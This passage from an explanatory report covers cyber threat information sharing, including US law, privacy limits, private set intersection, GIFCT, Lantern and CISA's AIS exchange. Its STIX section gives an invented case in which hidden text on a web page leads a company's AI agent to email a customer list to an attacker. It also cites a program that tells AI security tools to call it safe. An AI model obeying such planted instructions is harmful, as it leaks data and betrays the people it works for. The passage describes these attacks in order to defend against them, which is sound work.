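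The limits on regulators are narrow. They apply only to the data a company shares, so an agency can still open its own investigation and ask for the same facts. They also protect only "lawful" activities and those that follow mandatory standards. A regulator who suspects the bed maker's security was illegally weak might argue that the limits don't apply.

Reporting rules introduced after the 2015 Act can expose companies further. The law firm Wiley Rein's *IG Report Finds Cyber Info Sharing Works But Barriers Remain* (2024) cites SEC rules that require listed companies to disclose incidents publicly, without the Act's protections. Wiley Rein represents large companies and helped pass the Act, so it has reasons to prefer voluntary sharing. Still, a company that must soon publish an account of an incident may be less willing to send its peers a franker one.

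It is unclear whether the law protects a company that shares data it promised a customer it would keep confidential. Section 108 leaves existing and future contracts in force, but the liability protection requires courts to dismiss claims over sharing. The customer could rely on the first provision and the company on the second. Most lawyers would probably advise the company to renegotiate the contract rather than test the question in court.

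Receiving a warning also carries some risk. The Act doesn't require a company to act on one, but ordinary negligence law still applies. If the bed maker's sharing group had sent it the malicious domain a day before the attack and nobody had added the domain to the blocklist, the employees' lawyers would mention this in court. A small company that can't keep up with a stream of warnings may feel safer not receiving them.

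### When competitors confer

Companies had some reassurance about antitrust law even before the Act. In April 2014 the US Justice Department and the FTC said in a joint policy statement that properly designed sharing of cybersecurity information was unlikely to raise antitrust concerns, because the information is usually technical and very different from prices, costs or business plans. They would judge each arrangement by its overall effect on competition, and they noted that sharing can make companies more secure and efficient.

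The statement built on a decision from 2000, when the Justice Department told the Electric Power Research Institute, an industry research body, that it had no plans to challenge a program for energy companies to exchange information about security threats. The participants had agreed not to use the program to share prices or other commercially sensitive information.

The 2014 statement still appears to be in effect, although the two agencies withdrew their general 2000 guidelines on collaboration among competitors in December 2024. The statement's reasoning about technical data doesn't depend on those guidelines, but companies now have less help in judging arrangements that go beyond sharing such data, such as a joint decision to block a customer.

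The statement is also weaker than the Act because it only describes how two agencies intend to enforce the law. It doesn't bind courts, and private parties can bring their own antitrust suits and claim triple damages. The Act's exemption covers those suits too. If the Act expired for good, a sharing group would have to rely on the statement and on its own rules about what members may discuss. That would probably be enough for a group that exchanges hashes and domain names.

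### Lapses and the Senate dispute

Congress has let the Act lapse twice. It first expired on September 30, 2025, as a government shutdown began, and Congress revived it on November 12 in the bill that ended the shutdown. That extension ran out on January 30, 2026, during another funding dispute, and a few days later Congress restored the Act until September 30, 2026. On September 1, DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *Stopgap funding bill temporarily extends key cyber info-sharing law* that a new funding package would extend the Act to December 11, 2026.

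Information that companies shared while the Act was in force stays protected after it expires. A lapse affects only what they share afterward.

A ten-year renewal has support in both parties. The main obstacle is Senator Rand Paul, the Kentucky Republican who chairs the Senate Homeland Security Committee. Roll Call reports that Paul will accept a long renewal only with an amendment, largely unrelated to attack data, to stop the government from pressing social media companies to restrict speech. Paul objects to contacts between the agency CISA and those companies during the Biden administration, including over posts about COVID-19 and the 2020 election. Gary Peters, the committee's senior Democrat, accuses Paul of confusing the agency with the Act that shares its initials.

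Peters has sponsored two bills to extend the Act through fiscal 2035. One would leave it unchanged, and the other would also have protected companies retroactively for the first lapse. The House Homeland Security Committee unanimously approved a renewal through 2035 with some changes, but the full House had not taken it up by October 9.

On November 2, *Industry groups urge Congress to renew cyber threat-sharing law through defense authorization* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reported that banks, utilities and other industries wanted Congress to add a renewal of the Act through 2035 to the annual defense bill. Paul's committee would then not have to approve a separate bill. If this fails, Congress will have to pass another short extension or let the Act lapse a third time. The longer renewal will then fall to the new Congress in January, and Peters, who is retiring, won't be there to sponsor it.

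### Does legal protection change what companies do?

Industry groups argue that companies would share less without the Act. They may be right, but their support is weak evidence of this. Legal protection has almost no downside for companies, so they would ask for it even if it had little effect on how much they shared.

Several of the people Sedenberg and Dempsey interviewed said the Act's protection from lawsuits hadn't changed how they saw the risks of sharing. Some worried more about publicity. After Edward Snowden's 2013 revelations about government surveillance, they hesitated to give US agencies anything, whatever the formal rules, in case their customers found out. But the interviews took place within about two years of the Act's passage, and Sedenberg and Dempsey thought it might be too early to call the Act a failure.

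A later official review was more favorable to the Act but found some of the same fears. According to Wiley Rein's summary, the inspectors general of the intelligence agencies and six government departments judged sharing under the Act to be "adequate", but found that competitive and legal concerns still held companies back, as did fear of the regulatory consequences of cooperating with law enforcement. The gaps in the Act could explain this, since most of the lawsuits and investigations that companies worry about concern the break-in itself. Many security teams may also never have had a lawyer explain what the Act covers. We can't tell from a rating of "adequate" how much companies would have shared without the Act.

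The first lapse, six weeks in the autumn of 2025 when companies had no protection under the Act for anything new they shared, offers a rough test of whether that protection is essential. If it were, sharing would probably have fallen sharply. Michael Daniel of the Cyber Threat Alliance saw little change in the year that followed, and nobody seems to have published figures showing a drop.

This is a weak test. Many companies expected Congress to renew the Act and may have kept sharing for that reason. The government shutdown covered the same six weeks and kept many federal employees at home, so a fall in exchanges with the government would have been hard to interpret. The members of Daniel's group are unusual because exchanging data is part of their business, so they would probably be among the last to stop.

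Daniel suggested that the uncertainty may have put off newcomers. Established members have signed agreements and routines that their legal departments approved years ago, but a company that wants to join now has to ask its lawyers to approve an arrangement whose legal basis may disappear within days.

The two-firm game shows how a law can remove a real fear of lawsuits and still change little. Suppose lawsuits over the sharing itself account for 1 of the 4 that a firm loses by sharing. A law that removes this loss lowers the threshold for *w*, the firm's weight on the next round, from 0.4 to 0.3. Firms with a *w* between 0.3 and 0.4 start sharing, but more patient firms already did, and less patient ones still won't. The Act's effect depends on how many companies are close to the threshold, which nobody has measured.

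The antivirus companies and most of the large industry centers were sharing long before the Act, which suggests that many companies don't need its protection. We would learn more from companies that have never shared anything. If the Act lapses on December 11, the ISACs could help settle whether the protection matters by publishing how many companies apply to join each month, and how many indicators existing members contribute, before and after that date.

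## Personal data in attack records

A company that no longer fears a lawsuit still has to decide what to do with information about other people. Suppose the "Revised invoice" email came from the hacked account of Dana Ruiz, a bookkeeper at a small steel company. The bed maker's circle of suppliers can watch for more of these emails if they know Ruiz's address. But sharing the address also reveals the hack to a dozen companies, and some may keep blocking Ruiz's messages long after Ruiz changes the password.

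### Which records identify people

| Record | Whom it may identify | What others lose without it |
|---|---|---|
| Network (IP) address | The subscriber to an internet connection, who may not know that an attacker is using it | The address to block |
| Email content | The sender, the recipients and anyone the message mentions | The wording and sender by which they could recognize the same message |
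| Account details, such as a username or phone number | The account holder, who may be the offender or someone whose account the offender stole | The link between one offender's accounts on different services |
| Chat logs | Both sides of the conversation, including victims | Evidence of what the offender wanted and how they won the victim's trust |

Companies can share a file's hash without revealing anything about its victims. The records in the table are harder to share because the part that identifies someone is often the part that other companies need to search for. If the bed maker deletes the last number of the IP address 203.0.113.57, the remaining numbers match 256 addresses. A supplier that blocks all of them to stop one attacker may also block 255 harmless addresses.

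The Department of Homeland Security and Department of Justice's *Guidance to Assist Non-Federal Entities to Share Cyber Threat Indicators* (2024) gives a similar example. An attacker takes over one employee's account at a large corporation and uses it to send phishing emails to other companies. Those companies can't realistically detect the attack without the employee's exact email address, because the corporation sends so much legitimate email that filtering its whole domain would raise too many false alarms.

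### What the law allows

Under the 2015 Act, a company must remove unrelated personal information only if it knows, when it shares, that the information is about a specific person (U.S. Code, *Authorizations for preventing, detecting, analyzing, and mitigating cybersecurity threats*). The company can review each indicator itself or use software to do so.

The two departments explain how this applies to a phishing email. A company can usually share the sender's address, the subject line, the text, the attachment and any malicious link. It should usually remove the recipients' names. The bed maker could therefore share Ruiz's address but would leave out the name of the clerk who opened the file. If it helps others to know who the attacker targeted, a description such as "accounts staff" is normally enough. A job title can still identify someone, such as the chief executive of a named company.

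This duty is fairly light because the Act covers only information that the company knows to be personal. The departments point out that privacy rules often go further and cover any information that someone could link to a person. Under the Act, the bed maker can share an IP address without finding out who pays for the connection. The Act also overrides other privacy laws for sharing done under it, so if Congress lets the Act lapse, companies will have to check new exchanges against those laws again.

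European law defines personal data more broadly. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers information about anyone who is reasonably likely to be identifiable, even if the company holding it doesn't know who they are. In a 2016 case brought by the German politician Patrick Breyer, the EU's Court of Justice held that even a temporary IP address can be personal data for a website operator that has a legal way to identify the user through the internet provider.

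Companies in Europe can still share such data for security. The GDPR lets them process personal data for a "legitimate interest" unless the person's own interests outweigh it. Recital 49, in the regulation's preamble, says network security is a legitimate interest, as long as the processing is strictly necessary and proportionate. Sending Ruiz's address to companies that trade with the steel company would probably pass this test, but sending Ruiz's whole mailbox would not. Public authorities can't rely on legitimate interest for their official tasks, and further rules apply to data that leaves the EU.

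The EU's 2022 directive on network security, NIS2, requires member states to ensure that the companies it covers can voluntarily share indicators, attack methods and near misses. The GDPR still applies when they do.

### The objection to sharing with government

Civil-liberties groups such as the Electronic Frontier Foundation opposed the 2015 Act before it passed. They feared it would let the government collect personal information without a warrant, because companies could hand over that information even when privacy laws would otherwise forbid it.

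The text of the Act partly supports this fear. The Department of Homeland Security's channel automatically passes indicators to several other agencies, and the U.S. Code lets agencies use them for more than computer security. Agencies can use the indicators to respond to a specific threat of death, serious injury or serious economic harm, and to prosecute certain crimes, including identity theft, espionage and the theft of trade secrets.

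Supporters can reply that the Act forbids any use it doesn't list and doesn't require companies to share anything. It also requires guidelines that limit how long agencies keep indicators and make agencies promptly destroy personal information they know is unrelated to a permitted use. Agencies must themselves remove unrelated personal information before they share an indicator, and inspectors general must report to Congress every two years on whether the removal rules are good enough.

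These limits are substantial, but the people they protect can do little to enforce them. Nobody has to tell Ruiz that a federal agency holds the address, and Ruiz can't find out through a public-records request because the Act exempts shared indicators. This matters little for a list of file hashes, but much more for emails and chat logs, where a company has to judge for itself which personal details are directly related to the threat.

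### Stripping, hashing and private matching

The simplest technical remedy is to delete the fields that identify people. The bed maker can automatically remove the "To" line from the phishing email and the clerk's username from its logs. Free text is harder to clean because a name can appear anywhere in it. Freudiger, De Cristofaro and Brito note in *Controlled Data Sharing for Collaborative Predictive Blacklisting* (2015) that removing identifying details makes security data less useful, and that outsiders can sometimes still work out whom the data describes.

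Companies could also replace each IP address with its hash. Two companies could then compare hashes, and a match would show that the same address had attacked both. A hash can't be run backward, so the hashes seem to reveal nothing else.

This fails because anyone who receives the list can hash every routable address in IPv4, the older and shorter IP address format, and see which results appear on the list. Freudiger and colleagues put the number of these addresses at about 3.7 billion. A computer that calculates 100 million hashes a second would finish in 37 seconds. Email addresses are more varied, but a recipient can try every address in a leaked customer database. The companies could mix a secret key into each hash, which would stop outsiders from guessing but not the companies themselves, since they all need the key.

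A better method is private set intersection, which lets two parties find the entries their lists have in common without revealing the rest. In one version, the companies agree on a prime number and a way to turn each address into a number smaller than the prime, and each chooses a secret exponent. Suppose the prime is 23, the bed maker's exponent is 3 and the supplier's is 7, and both have seen an address that becomes 5.

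1. The bed maker calculates 5³ = 125, divides by 23 and sends the supplier the remainder, 10.
2. The supplier calculates 10⁷, divides by 23 and sends back the remainder, 14.
3. The supplier does the same with its own list. It calculates 5⁷, divides by 23 and sends the remainder, 17.
4. The bed maker calculates 17³, divides by 23 and also gets 14.

The results match because (5³)⁷ and (5⁷)³ are the same number. The bed maker now knows that the supplier has seen this address too. For the other addresses, it sees only numbers that match nothing on its own list. It can't find out what they stand for by guessing, because testing a guess takes the supplier's exponent as well as its own. Real systems use numbers hundreds of digits long, so nobody can feasibly work out the exponents.

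The companies can reveal even less if the supplier shuffles its replies in step 2. The bed maker then learns how many addresses they have in common but not which ones. This lets the companies find out whether sharing would be worthwhile before they share anything.

### Choosing partners and predicting attackers

Freudiger and colleagues tested whether companies could use these methods to predict who would attack them next. They used two months of firewall logs from DShield, a website that collects them from volunteers. The logs contained about 2 billion entries from 800,000 contributors, and each entry gave a suspected attacker's IP address, the time and the type of service targeted. They removed contributors who had reported very little, which left 188,522.

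They then drew 100 contributors at random and counted how many attacking addresses each of the 4,950 possible pairs had in common. The 50 pairs that shared the most addresses became partners. Partners told each other about every attack from the addresses they had both seen and kept the rest of their logs private. A program used five days of records to predict which addresses would attack each contributor the next day. The researchers made these predictions for a week of attacks and repeated the experiment with 100 random groups.

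A company gains from hearing about attackers it already knows because the program gives recent attacks far more weight. The latest day counts for 0.9, the day before for 0.09, the day before that for 0.009, and so on. Suppose an address attacked the bed maker on Monday and a supplier on Thursday. In the bed maker's forecast for Friday, the supplier's record counts for 0.9 and the bed maker's own for only 0.0009.

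Contributors with a partner correctly predicted 105% more attacks on average than they did alone. Choosing partners instead by overlap as a share of the two contributors' combined lists reduced the average gain to 58%, because this measure favored partners with short lists, who had less data to share. Two measures based on correlation produced gains of just under 40%, partly because they paired contributors who were too similar.

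Partners who shared their full logs were only slightly better at predicting attacks than those who shared records of attackers they had in common. Full sharing also raised the number of false predictions by 55%, compared with 4% for limited sharing. With 200 addresses on each list, a company could privately check 99 potential partners in less than a minute on a desktop computer of the time.

The 105% applies only to the contributors who got a partner, about 19 in every 100. The researchers matched them centrally. Real companies would have to agree to work together, and a large company might see little reason to choose a small one. Partners from the same industry might have done better than these, which came from a random sample. The logs are more than a decade old. A correct prediction means only that an address turned up again in a firewall log, and many such visits are automated probes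 that would have failed anyway.

The method also assumes that both sides use their real lists. A dishonest company could add addresses it was curious about and learn which of them its partner had seen. *Privacy-Friendly Collaboration for Cyber Threat Mitigation* (2014), an earlier paper by Freudiger and colleagues on the same project, argues that long-term partners would eventually detect cheating, but this offers less reassurance to a company dealing with a new partner.

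The main limit of private matching is that a company learns only about attackers it has already seen, so it gets no warning of new ones. The bed maker's attacker used a week-old domain that might not have been on anyone else's list. Private matching is a good way to find partners and track repeat attackers, but to warn a company about a new attacker, someone still has to reveal an indicator that the company doesn't have.

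### Terrorist content and shared fingerprints

Online platforms have more practice than most companies at sharing information about what their users do. The Global Internet Forum to Counter Terrorism (GIFCT), which technology companies founded in 2017, runs a database of hashes of terrorist images, videos and documents. A member that finds a terrorist video can add its hash, and other members can then search their own platforms for the video without receiving a copy or learning who posted it.

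Any edit to a file changes its ordinary hash, so GIFCT also uses perceptual hashes, which are similar for images that look alike. Members can recognize a video even after someone has cropped or compressed it. However, looser matching makes it easier to flag the wrong image.

At the end of 2024, GIFCT had 33 members and its database held about 2.3 million hashes of some 408,000 distinct items (GIFCT, 2025). Seven more companies joined in 2025, including the AI developer Anthropic, according to GIFCT's *Our Impact in 2025* (2026). Each member decides under its own rules what to do about a match, so a match doesn't automatically remove anything.

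Members rarely check one another's judgment, however. They can record whether they agree with a hash, but only about 2% of the hashes had any such feedback. Checking matters because about three-quarters of the labels that describe behavior were for "glorification" of terrorist acts, which is harder to judge than a threat or a bomb-making manual. A hash also identifies a video but not the reason for posting it, and a journalist reporting on an attack may upload the same clip as a supporter celebrating it.

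### Lantern and account signals

Hashes are of little use against an adult who befriends children online in order to abuse them, since there may be no image to match. Lantern, a program to fight child sexual exploitation, therefore also lets companies share account details. The Tech Coalition, an industry group, launched Lantern in 2023, and 31 companies had joined by the end of 2025, including three financial institutions.

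The Tech Coalition's *Lantern transparency report 2025* counts 983,602 signals that companies shared that year. Most were web addresses (574,702) or hashes (369,230), and only 6,941 were account information. But account information made up 96% of the signals about grooming. In one case, signals from Meta helped the payment company Block find 18 accounts linked to suspected sales or purchases of abuse material. Block would have struggled to recognize these payments on its own.

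It is hard to tell how much Lantern achieves overall. Companies reported acting on about 31,500 accounts in 2025 because of its signals, down from 102,082 in the Tech Coalition's *Lantern Transparency Report 2024*, although they shared more signals in 2025. The Tech Coalition calls its figures a minimum because companies report results voluntarily, and it warns that changes in how they track results affect comparisons between years. But 21 companies shared results during 2025, up from nine the year before, so missing reports probably don't explain the whole drop. The Tech Coalition also mentions that account signals fell and that some old signals were about activity companies had already dealt with.

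Lantern has stricter safeguards than a typical exchange of indicators. A company must review a case manually before sharing a signal, and the recipient must investigate for itself before acting. If the suspected offender is a child, the signal should go only to the company directly concerned. Members also promise not to accept signals from governments and to disclose any government request within 14 days, according to BSR, a consultancy that assessed Lantern's effects on human rights before its launch.

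These rules may weaken under pressure. BSR warned that laws could push companies to act on every signal they receive, perhaps automatically. Small platforms have the fewest staff to check signals. *Hash Databases, Due Diligence, and the Boundaries of Government Oversight* (2025) raises the same concern in its summary of a discussion at the Global Network Initiative, a group that works on free expression and privacy online. It also warns that inconsistent definitions of terrorism could let companies gradually use signals for less justified purposes. It adds that mistakes fall more heavily on groups such as Muslims and LGBTQ+ people, and that users may get no explanation or way to appeal.

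An appeal is also harder when the mistake began at another company. Suppose platform A wrongly links a user to child abuse and shares the account name, and platform B then bans the user. B can reverse its own ban, but only A can delete the signal from Lantern, and the user may not know that A was involved. Companies deleted 453 pieces of account information in 2025, but the Tech Coalition's report doesn't separate corrections from routine deletions or give the number of successful appeals. If 1% of the 31,500 account actions were mistakes, the owners of about 315 accounts would have been wrongly suspected of links to child abuse, which could ruin their lives.

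One participant in the Global Network Initiative's discussion thought that giving up these systems would probably harm human rights more than using them. That seems right for child abuse, because offenders move between platforms and no single company sees the whole pattern. It is also a reason to measure how often the systems are wrong. BSR suggested that the Tech Coalition look into letting outside auditors and trusted researchers examine Lantern's database once the program was more established. The reviewers could take a random sample of account signals, check the original evidence and publish the share that were mistaken.

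## Machine-readable formats and the US government's automated exchange

After a company decides what it is willing to reveal, it has to get the information into other companies' defenses. Someone at each supplier can copy a single domain name from an email into a blocklist, but thousands of malicious domains appear every day, too many to copy by hand. Security tools therefore exchange indicators in a standard format that software can read. Since 2016 the US government has used this format to run a free exchange called Automated Indicator Sharing (AIS), and government auditors have reviewed the results five times.

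### From a hidden instruction to a blocking rule

Suppose the bed maker uses an AI agent to compare steel prices on suppliers' websites. The agent can also search the company's files and send email. The logs show that it has emailed a customer list to a stranger. An analyst traces the problem to a page on the (invented) domain steel-prices.example. The page contains instructions for any AI agent to find a customer list and send it to the attacker, written in white on a white background where people can't see them. Security staff call this prompt injection because the attacker puts instructions into text that the model reads.

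The analyst describes the domain in STIX, the standard format for threat data. The Department of Homeland Security began developing STIX in 2012 and passed it to OASIS, an international standards body, in 2015. A STIX record is a piece of text with labeled fields:

```json
{
  "type": "indicator",
  "spec_version": "2.1",
  "id": "indicator--3f1c9a52-7d0e-4b6a-9c41-5e8a2d7b6f10",
  "created": "2026-12-01T09:30:00.000Z",
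  "modified": "2026-12-01T09:30:00.000Z",
  "name": "Site with hidden instructions for AI agents",
  "description": "Hidden text tells agents to email customer lists.",
  "indicator_types": ["malicious-activity"],
  "pattern": "[domain-name:value = 'steel-prices.example']",
  "pattern_type": "stix",
  "valid_from": "2026-12-01T09:30:00Z",
  "valid_until": "2026-12-31T09:30:00Z",
  "confidence": 85,
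  "object_marking_refs": [
    "marking-definition--34098fce-860f-48ae-8e50-ebd3cc5e41da"
  ]
}
```

The "pattern" line specifies what the recipient's software should look for, and the "valid" lines set when it should start and stop. Confidence runs from 0 to 100. If the bed maker later finds a mistake, it can send a new version with the same ID.

The long code at the end stands for "green" in the Traffic Light Protocol, a set of color labels for how widely a recipient may share information. Red information is only for the people in the original conversation. Amber information can go to others in the recipient's organization who need it, and to its clients. Green information can go to a wider community but not to the public, and "clear" (formerly white) information can be shared without limit. A recipient who wants to share more widely than the label allows has to ask the sender. The labels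 depend on trust, since nothing technical stops a recipient from forwarding a red record.

The record then travels by TAXII, the standard protocol for sending threat data:

1. The bed maker's software uploads the record to its sharing group's TAXII server, which stores it in a "collection" that members can read.
2. Another supplier's software logs in to the server every few minutes and asks for everything new.
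3. The software applies the supplier's own rules. It might reject records with a confidence below 70, or any domain on a list of sites known to be safe.
4. It turns the pattern into a rule for the supplier's web filter, which will block steel-prices.example until December 31.
5. When the supplier's own purchasing agent tries to open the page, the filter refuses and logs the attempt.

Nobody at the supplier has to read anything, so the whole process can take minutes. But mistakes spread just as fast. If the analyst had accidentally entered a real steel company's domain, other suppliers' filters might have blocked it before anyone noticed.

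### What the record leaves out

The record blocks one website. The attacker can move the same hidden text to a new domain the same day, and the pattern will no longer match. The analyst could share the text itself, but the attacker can replace "customer list" with "client file" and get the same result. A STIX pattern compares strings of characters, so it won't match an instruction that has the same meaning in different words.

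Recording what the agent did is even harder. It opened a web page, searched the company's files and attached one of them to an email. The bed maker had permitted each step, and only the sequence was harmful. STIX patterns can specify that one event must follow another within a certain time, and the standard has objects for files, emails and network connections. But it has none for a prompt, an agent's permissions or a call to one of its tools. The analyst could describe the sequence in the free-text field, where people could read it but other companies' software couldn't act on it.

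*Beyond Predictable Paths* (2026) finds that there is no standard for reporting security incidents involving AI agents. It argues that agents need one because their incidents unfold over many steps and involve several components that affect one another.

STIX allows extensions. OASIS requires anyone who adds new fields to publish a formal definition of them, and a committee decides which definitions go into a common repository. The *Cisco Integrated AI Security and Safety Framework Report* (2025) proposes new fields for threats such as prompt injection and model poisoning, in which an attacker corrupts a model. The security firm dogesec has designed an object that holds a prompt, with a separate indicator that describes the intent behind it. It later set out to build a prototype that takes malicious prompts from an existing collection, tests them against detection rules and converts the results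 to STIX.

Exchanging large numbers of prompts may not help much, since attackers can easily reword them. *The Anatomy of a Prompt Injection* (2026) argues that defenders need to know an injection's purpose more than its exact wording. It breaks each injection into components that companies could share in STIX. One of its examples is a malicious program containing text that tells AI security tools to report the program as harmless. The table compares this example with the bed maker's case.

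| Component | Steel-price page | Malicious program |
|---|---|---|
| Carrier | A web page | A program file |
| Delivery | Indirect: the agent reads the page while doing another task | Indirect: a security tool reads the file to analyze it |
| Persistence | None | None |
| Intent | Steal data | Make the tool call the file safe |
| Return channel | Email to the attacker | None |

A supplier with this record could search for any case in which an outside web page led an agent to email a file, whatever the page's exact wording. The trick in the malicious program failed against the models that the security company Check Point tested. *The Anatomy of a Prompt Injection* argues that it is still worth recording, because defenders can use the same description to search for more effective versions.

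These are all proposals, and there seems to be no official STIX extension for AI yet. An extension would be useful only if recipients' tools could read it. For example, a web filter that doesn't recognize a prompt object will probably ignore it.

The most useful addition for now is a common vocabulary. MITRE, a US nonprofit research organization, maintains ATLAS, a public catalog of attack methods against AI systems, similar to its older ATT&CK catalog for ordinary computer systems. Each method has a name and a number, such as AML.T0051.001 for indirect prompt injection. The bed maker can link its domain record to that entry. A company that finds different hidden text on a different site can then see that it faces the same method, and a sharing group can count how often the method turns up.

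An ATLAS number only identifies a category of attack. The same number covers a page that steals customer lists and one that gets an agent to leave a good review. Other companies can't learn from it which permission the bed maker should have withheld, and a firewall can't use it to block an attack. Companies will still need to write an account of what happened, which their lawyers may discourage.

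### How AIS works

The 2015 Act required the Department of Homeland Security to set up a channel for companies to send indicators to the government. The department was already working on one, Automated Indicator Sharing (AIS), and launched it in March 2016. Companies, government agencies, ISACs and foreign organizations can join.

The DHS Office of Inspector General's *Biennial Report on DHS’ Implementation of the Cybersecurity Act of 2015* (2017), an early audit, describes how AIS worked. Participants sent unclassified indicators over an encrypted connection, and government staff removed unrelated personal information before sending the indicators to other participants. AIS didn't carry anything with a red label. Software now does most of the privacy check and refers doubtful records to a human reviewer. CISA, the agency that runs AIS, hides the sender's identity from other participants.

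AIS has three collections: one for federal agencies, a public one open to every participant, and one for companies that sign a closer agreement with CISA. The yearly figures below come from DHS OIG's *CISA Has Not Finalized Plans for Automated Cyber Threat Information Sharing* (2025). The last column includes some defensive measures as well as indicators.

| Year | Federal participants | Other participants | Indicators shared |
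|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 33 | 155 | 1,732,389 |
| 2018 | 33 | 219 | 4,407,831 |
| 2019 | 45 | 223 | 4,584,463 |
| 2020 | 52 | 252 | 12,041,366 |
| 2021 | 21 | 129 | 9,888,099 |
| 2022 | 18 | 117 | 809,844 |
| 2023 | 17 | 71 | 1,052,596 |
| 2024 | 18 | 87 | 10,281,582 |

Auditors have so far found little sign of the privacy abuses that civil-liberties groups feared. IC OIG's *Interagency Joint Report on Compliance with the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act* (2025), a review by the inspectors general of the intelligence agencies and six departments, covers 2023 and 2024. None of the agencies had received a notice that it had failed to remove personal information. Senior prosecutors generally couldn't recall using information shared under the Act as evidence in a case. But the Justice Department doesn't track such cases, and most of these answers came from the agencies themselves.

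### Why the number of indicators is misleading

Between 2020 and 2022, the number of AIS participants fell from 304 to 135 and the number of indicators fell by 93%. The Record's *CISA pledges to resolve issues with threat sharing system after watchdog report*, an account of DHS OIG's 2024 audit, attributes the decline in indicators largely to one federal agency, which stopped contributing because of unspecified security concerns about moving data from its own system to AIS. Since most of the missing indicators didn't come from companies, their loss doesn't show that companies had stopped wanting to share.

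CISA attributed part of the drop to one agency's departure, according to FedScoop's *CISA’s outreach issues hinder threat-sharing service, watchdog says*. DHS OIG later put that agency's contribution at about 9 million indicators. The yearly total fell by 11.2 million between 2020 and 2022, so the departure probably explains about four-fifths of the drop.

The recovery in 2024 was just as misleading. A cybersecurity platform that joined in March of that year and passes on data from its customers supplied 89% of the public collection and 83% of the federal one. Without it, the total would have been about 1.45 million, which is nearly 40% more than in 2023 but far less than the tenfold rise in the table.

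The table also seems to count many indicators twice. The 2024 total is the sum of the three collections, and the platform added more than 4 million indicators, probably the same ones, to both the public and the federal collections. The totals for earlier years are also in doubt. In DHS OIG's *Additional Progress Needed to Improve Information Sharing under the Cybersecurity Act* (2022), the auditors could not verify CISA's claim that sharing had more than doubled between 2019 and 2020. CISA had shut down its reporting dashboard in 2018 for lack of staff, so it had to ask a contractor to count the indicators. It also gave the auditors two conflicting diagrams of how data moved through the system.

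Even if there is a real rise in the total number of indicators, the additional ones may not reach the people who defend networks. The federal collection grew about tenfold between 2023 and 2024. Over the same period, according to IC OIG, the Justice Department received a third fewer indicators through AIS, down from 184,310 to 123,172. The Energy Department received about half again as many, up to 274,972. Both departments received only a small fraction of the 5.3 million available, perhaps because they filtered out the rest.

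The number of participants who contribute anything is a better guide to willingness to share. DHS OIG's *DHS Made Limited Progress to Improve Information Sharing under the Cybersecurity Act* (2020) found that only 2 of the 188 participants contributed in 2017, and 9 of 252 in 2018. The two-firm game would predict this for an exchange that lets members take data without giving any. All of these participants could use the Act's protection from lawsuits, but that wasn't enough to make most of them contribute.

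However, some of them may have wanted to share but lacked the necessary software or had found nothing new to report. An ISAC also counts as one participant even if it passes AIS data on to hundreds of companies, so the system reaches more organizations than the table shows.

### Missing context and a single feed

Recipients have complained about the quality of AIS data since the beginning. One agency told the auditors in 2017 that of the 11,447 indicators it had received the year before, only two or three had turned out to be malicious and related to an incident. However, low match rates like the one Tostes and colleagues found are normal. Independent tests that compare several sources judge indicator quality more fairly.

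The complaint about missing context is more serious because it recurs across audits. In 2020, DHS OIG reported that 11 of the 17 participants it asked couldn't tell from the indicators what to do about a threat. Six had to add information from other sources, and five said AIS was effective or helpful. Two years later, participants also complained about false alarms, and some companies had found harmless addresses in the public collection. CISA responded by improving its list of addresses that AIS should never send out.

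Much of this follows from the design. The department wanted to send out as many indicators as possible as quickly as possible, so it used an automated process with a fixed set of fields. Some fields that would have explained an indicator were optional or restricted. Indicators from classified sources often arrived without an explanation because the background stayed secret even after the government declassified the indicator.

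In the third AIS collection, by contrast, analysts read what companies submit and ask follow-up questions, so recipients learn more about each threat. But it contained only 6,151 indicators in 2024, compared with almost 5 million in the public collection. In 2017, one government analyst said that reviewing a single indicator could take up to an hour. If every indicator took an hour, ten analysts working full time would need more than 200 years to review the public collection for 2024.

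CISA tried a compromise in March 2022, when it launched a version of AIS that has more fields for context and lets CISA attach an "opinion score" showing whether other sources support an indicator. Companies can set their software to ignore indicators with low scores. This probably helps with false alarms, but the Commerce Department said that many AIS indicators in 2023 and 2024 lacked the context needed to tell whether they were still relevant.

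Some of CISA's information also arrives too late. One of the Treasury's two cybersecurity offices told its inspector general that it received information from CISA weeks or months after the attackers had been active. Most phishing sites would have stopped being useful to the attackers long before then. The office had chosen not to connect to AIS and got CISA's indicators through AlienVault, so the delay may not be typical of AIS.

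AIS also sends the same public feed to every industry. CISA officials told DHS OIG that participants were bothered less by the volume than by the difficulty of finding what was relevant to their own sector. A hospital and a pipeline operator have to search the same millions of records, and their security equipment may be able to hold only some of them. Some participants avoid unsorted data.

The single feed also discourages contributors. Some federal agencies can share only within their own sector, and AIS has no collection for that. Others are willing to share with US companies but not with the foreign organizations that can read the public collection. In May 2024 the Treasury started a separate feed of indicators for financial institutions, which suggests it saw a need AIS wasn't meeting.

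### The work of joining

AIS is free to join, but participants need software that can send and receive STIX records, and staff who know how to use it. In 2017, new members described failed connections and incompatible file formats, and wanted a detailed setup guide. Some companies got one follow-up call within 90 days and then heard nothing more, although they weren't sure which indicators to act on.

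Contributing to AIS takes more work than receiving data from it. In 2022, DHS OIG found that smaller agencies and companies could write a report and email it but didn't have the staff or tools to convert it into the AIS format. The bed maker would have the same problem. Its security contractor could easily describe the attack in two paragraphs, but someone would have to convert them to STIX before they could be shared through AIS.

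Software companies could do this work for their customers, but CISA officials said in 2025 that many security products still didn't fully support the latest versions of STIX and TAXII, so agencies couldn't load shared indicators into their own tools. Those versions were several years old by then. CISA had planned to upgrade AIS by December 2018, but it had to wait for OASIS to finish the new standards and didn't launch the upgrade until March 2022. New STIX fields for prompts and agents could take just as long to reach ordinary security products. AI companies that want to exchange such records soon will probably have to agree on a format among themselves.

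CISA also had no dedicated staff for AIS in 2017 and 2018, and by 2018 the program manager was spending only 20% of her time on it. According to The Record, CISA paused its efforts to promote AIS in May 2022 without explaining why. One major organization learned of AIS only through its own research.

The auditors blame the fall in participants partly on this lack of outreach. The pause itself can't be the main reason, because the number of participants had already halved between 2020 and 2021. But CISA had no strategy for keeping members before the pause either, so poor outreach may still have contributed. The number fell again, from 135 in 2022 to 88 in 2023, around the time CISA shut down the old version of AIS. Some members may have decided that switching to the new one wasn't worth the effort.

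The private participants the auditors interviewed for the 2025 report called AIS useful and effective. But only ten of the 135 participants the auditors asked for their views replied, and none of the ten were federal agencies. People who value a service are more likely to answer questions about it, and organizations that had already left weren't in the sample.

### An exchange without an approved plan

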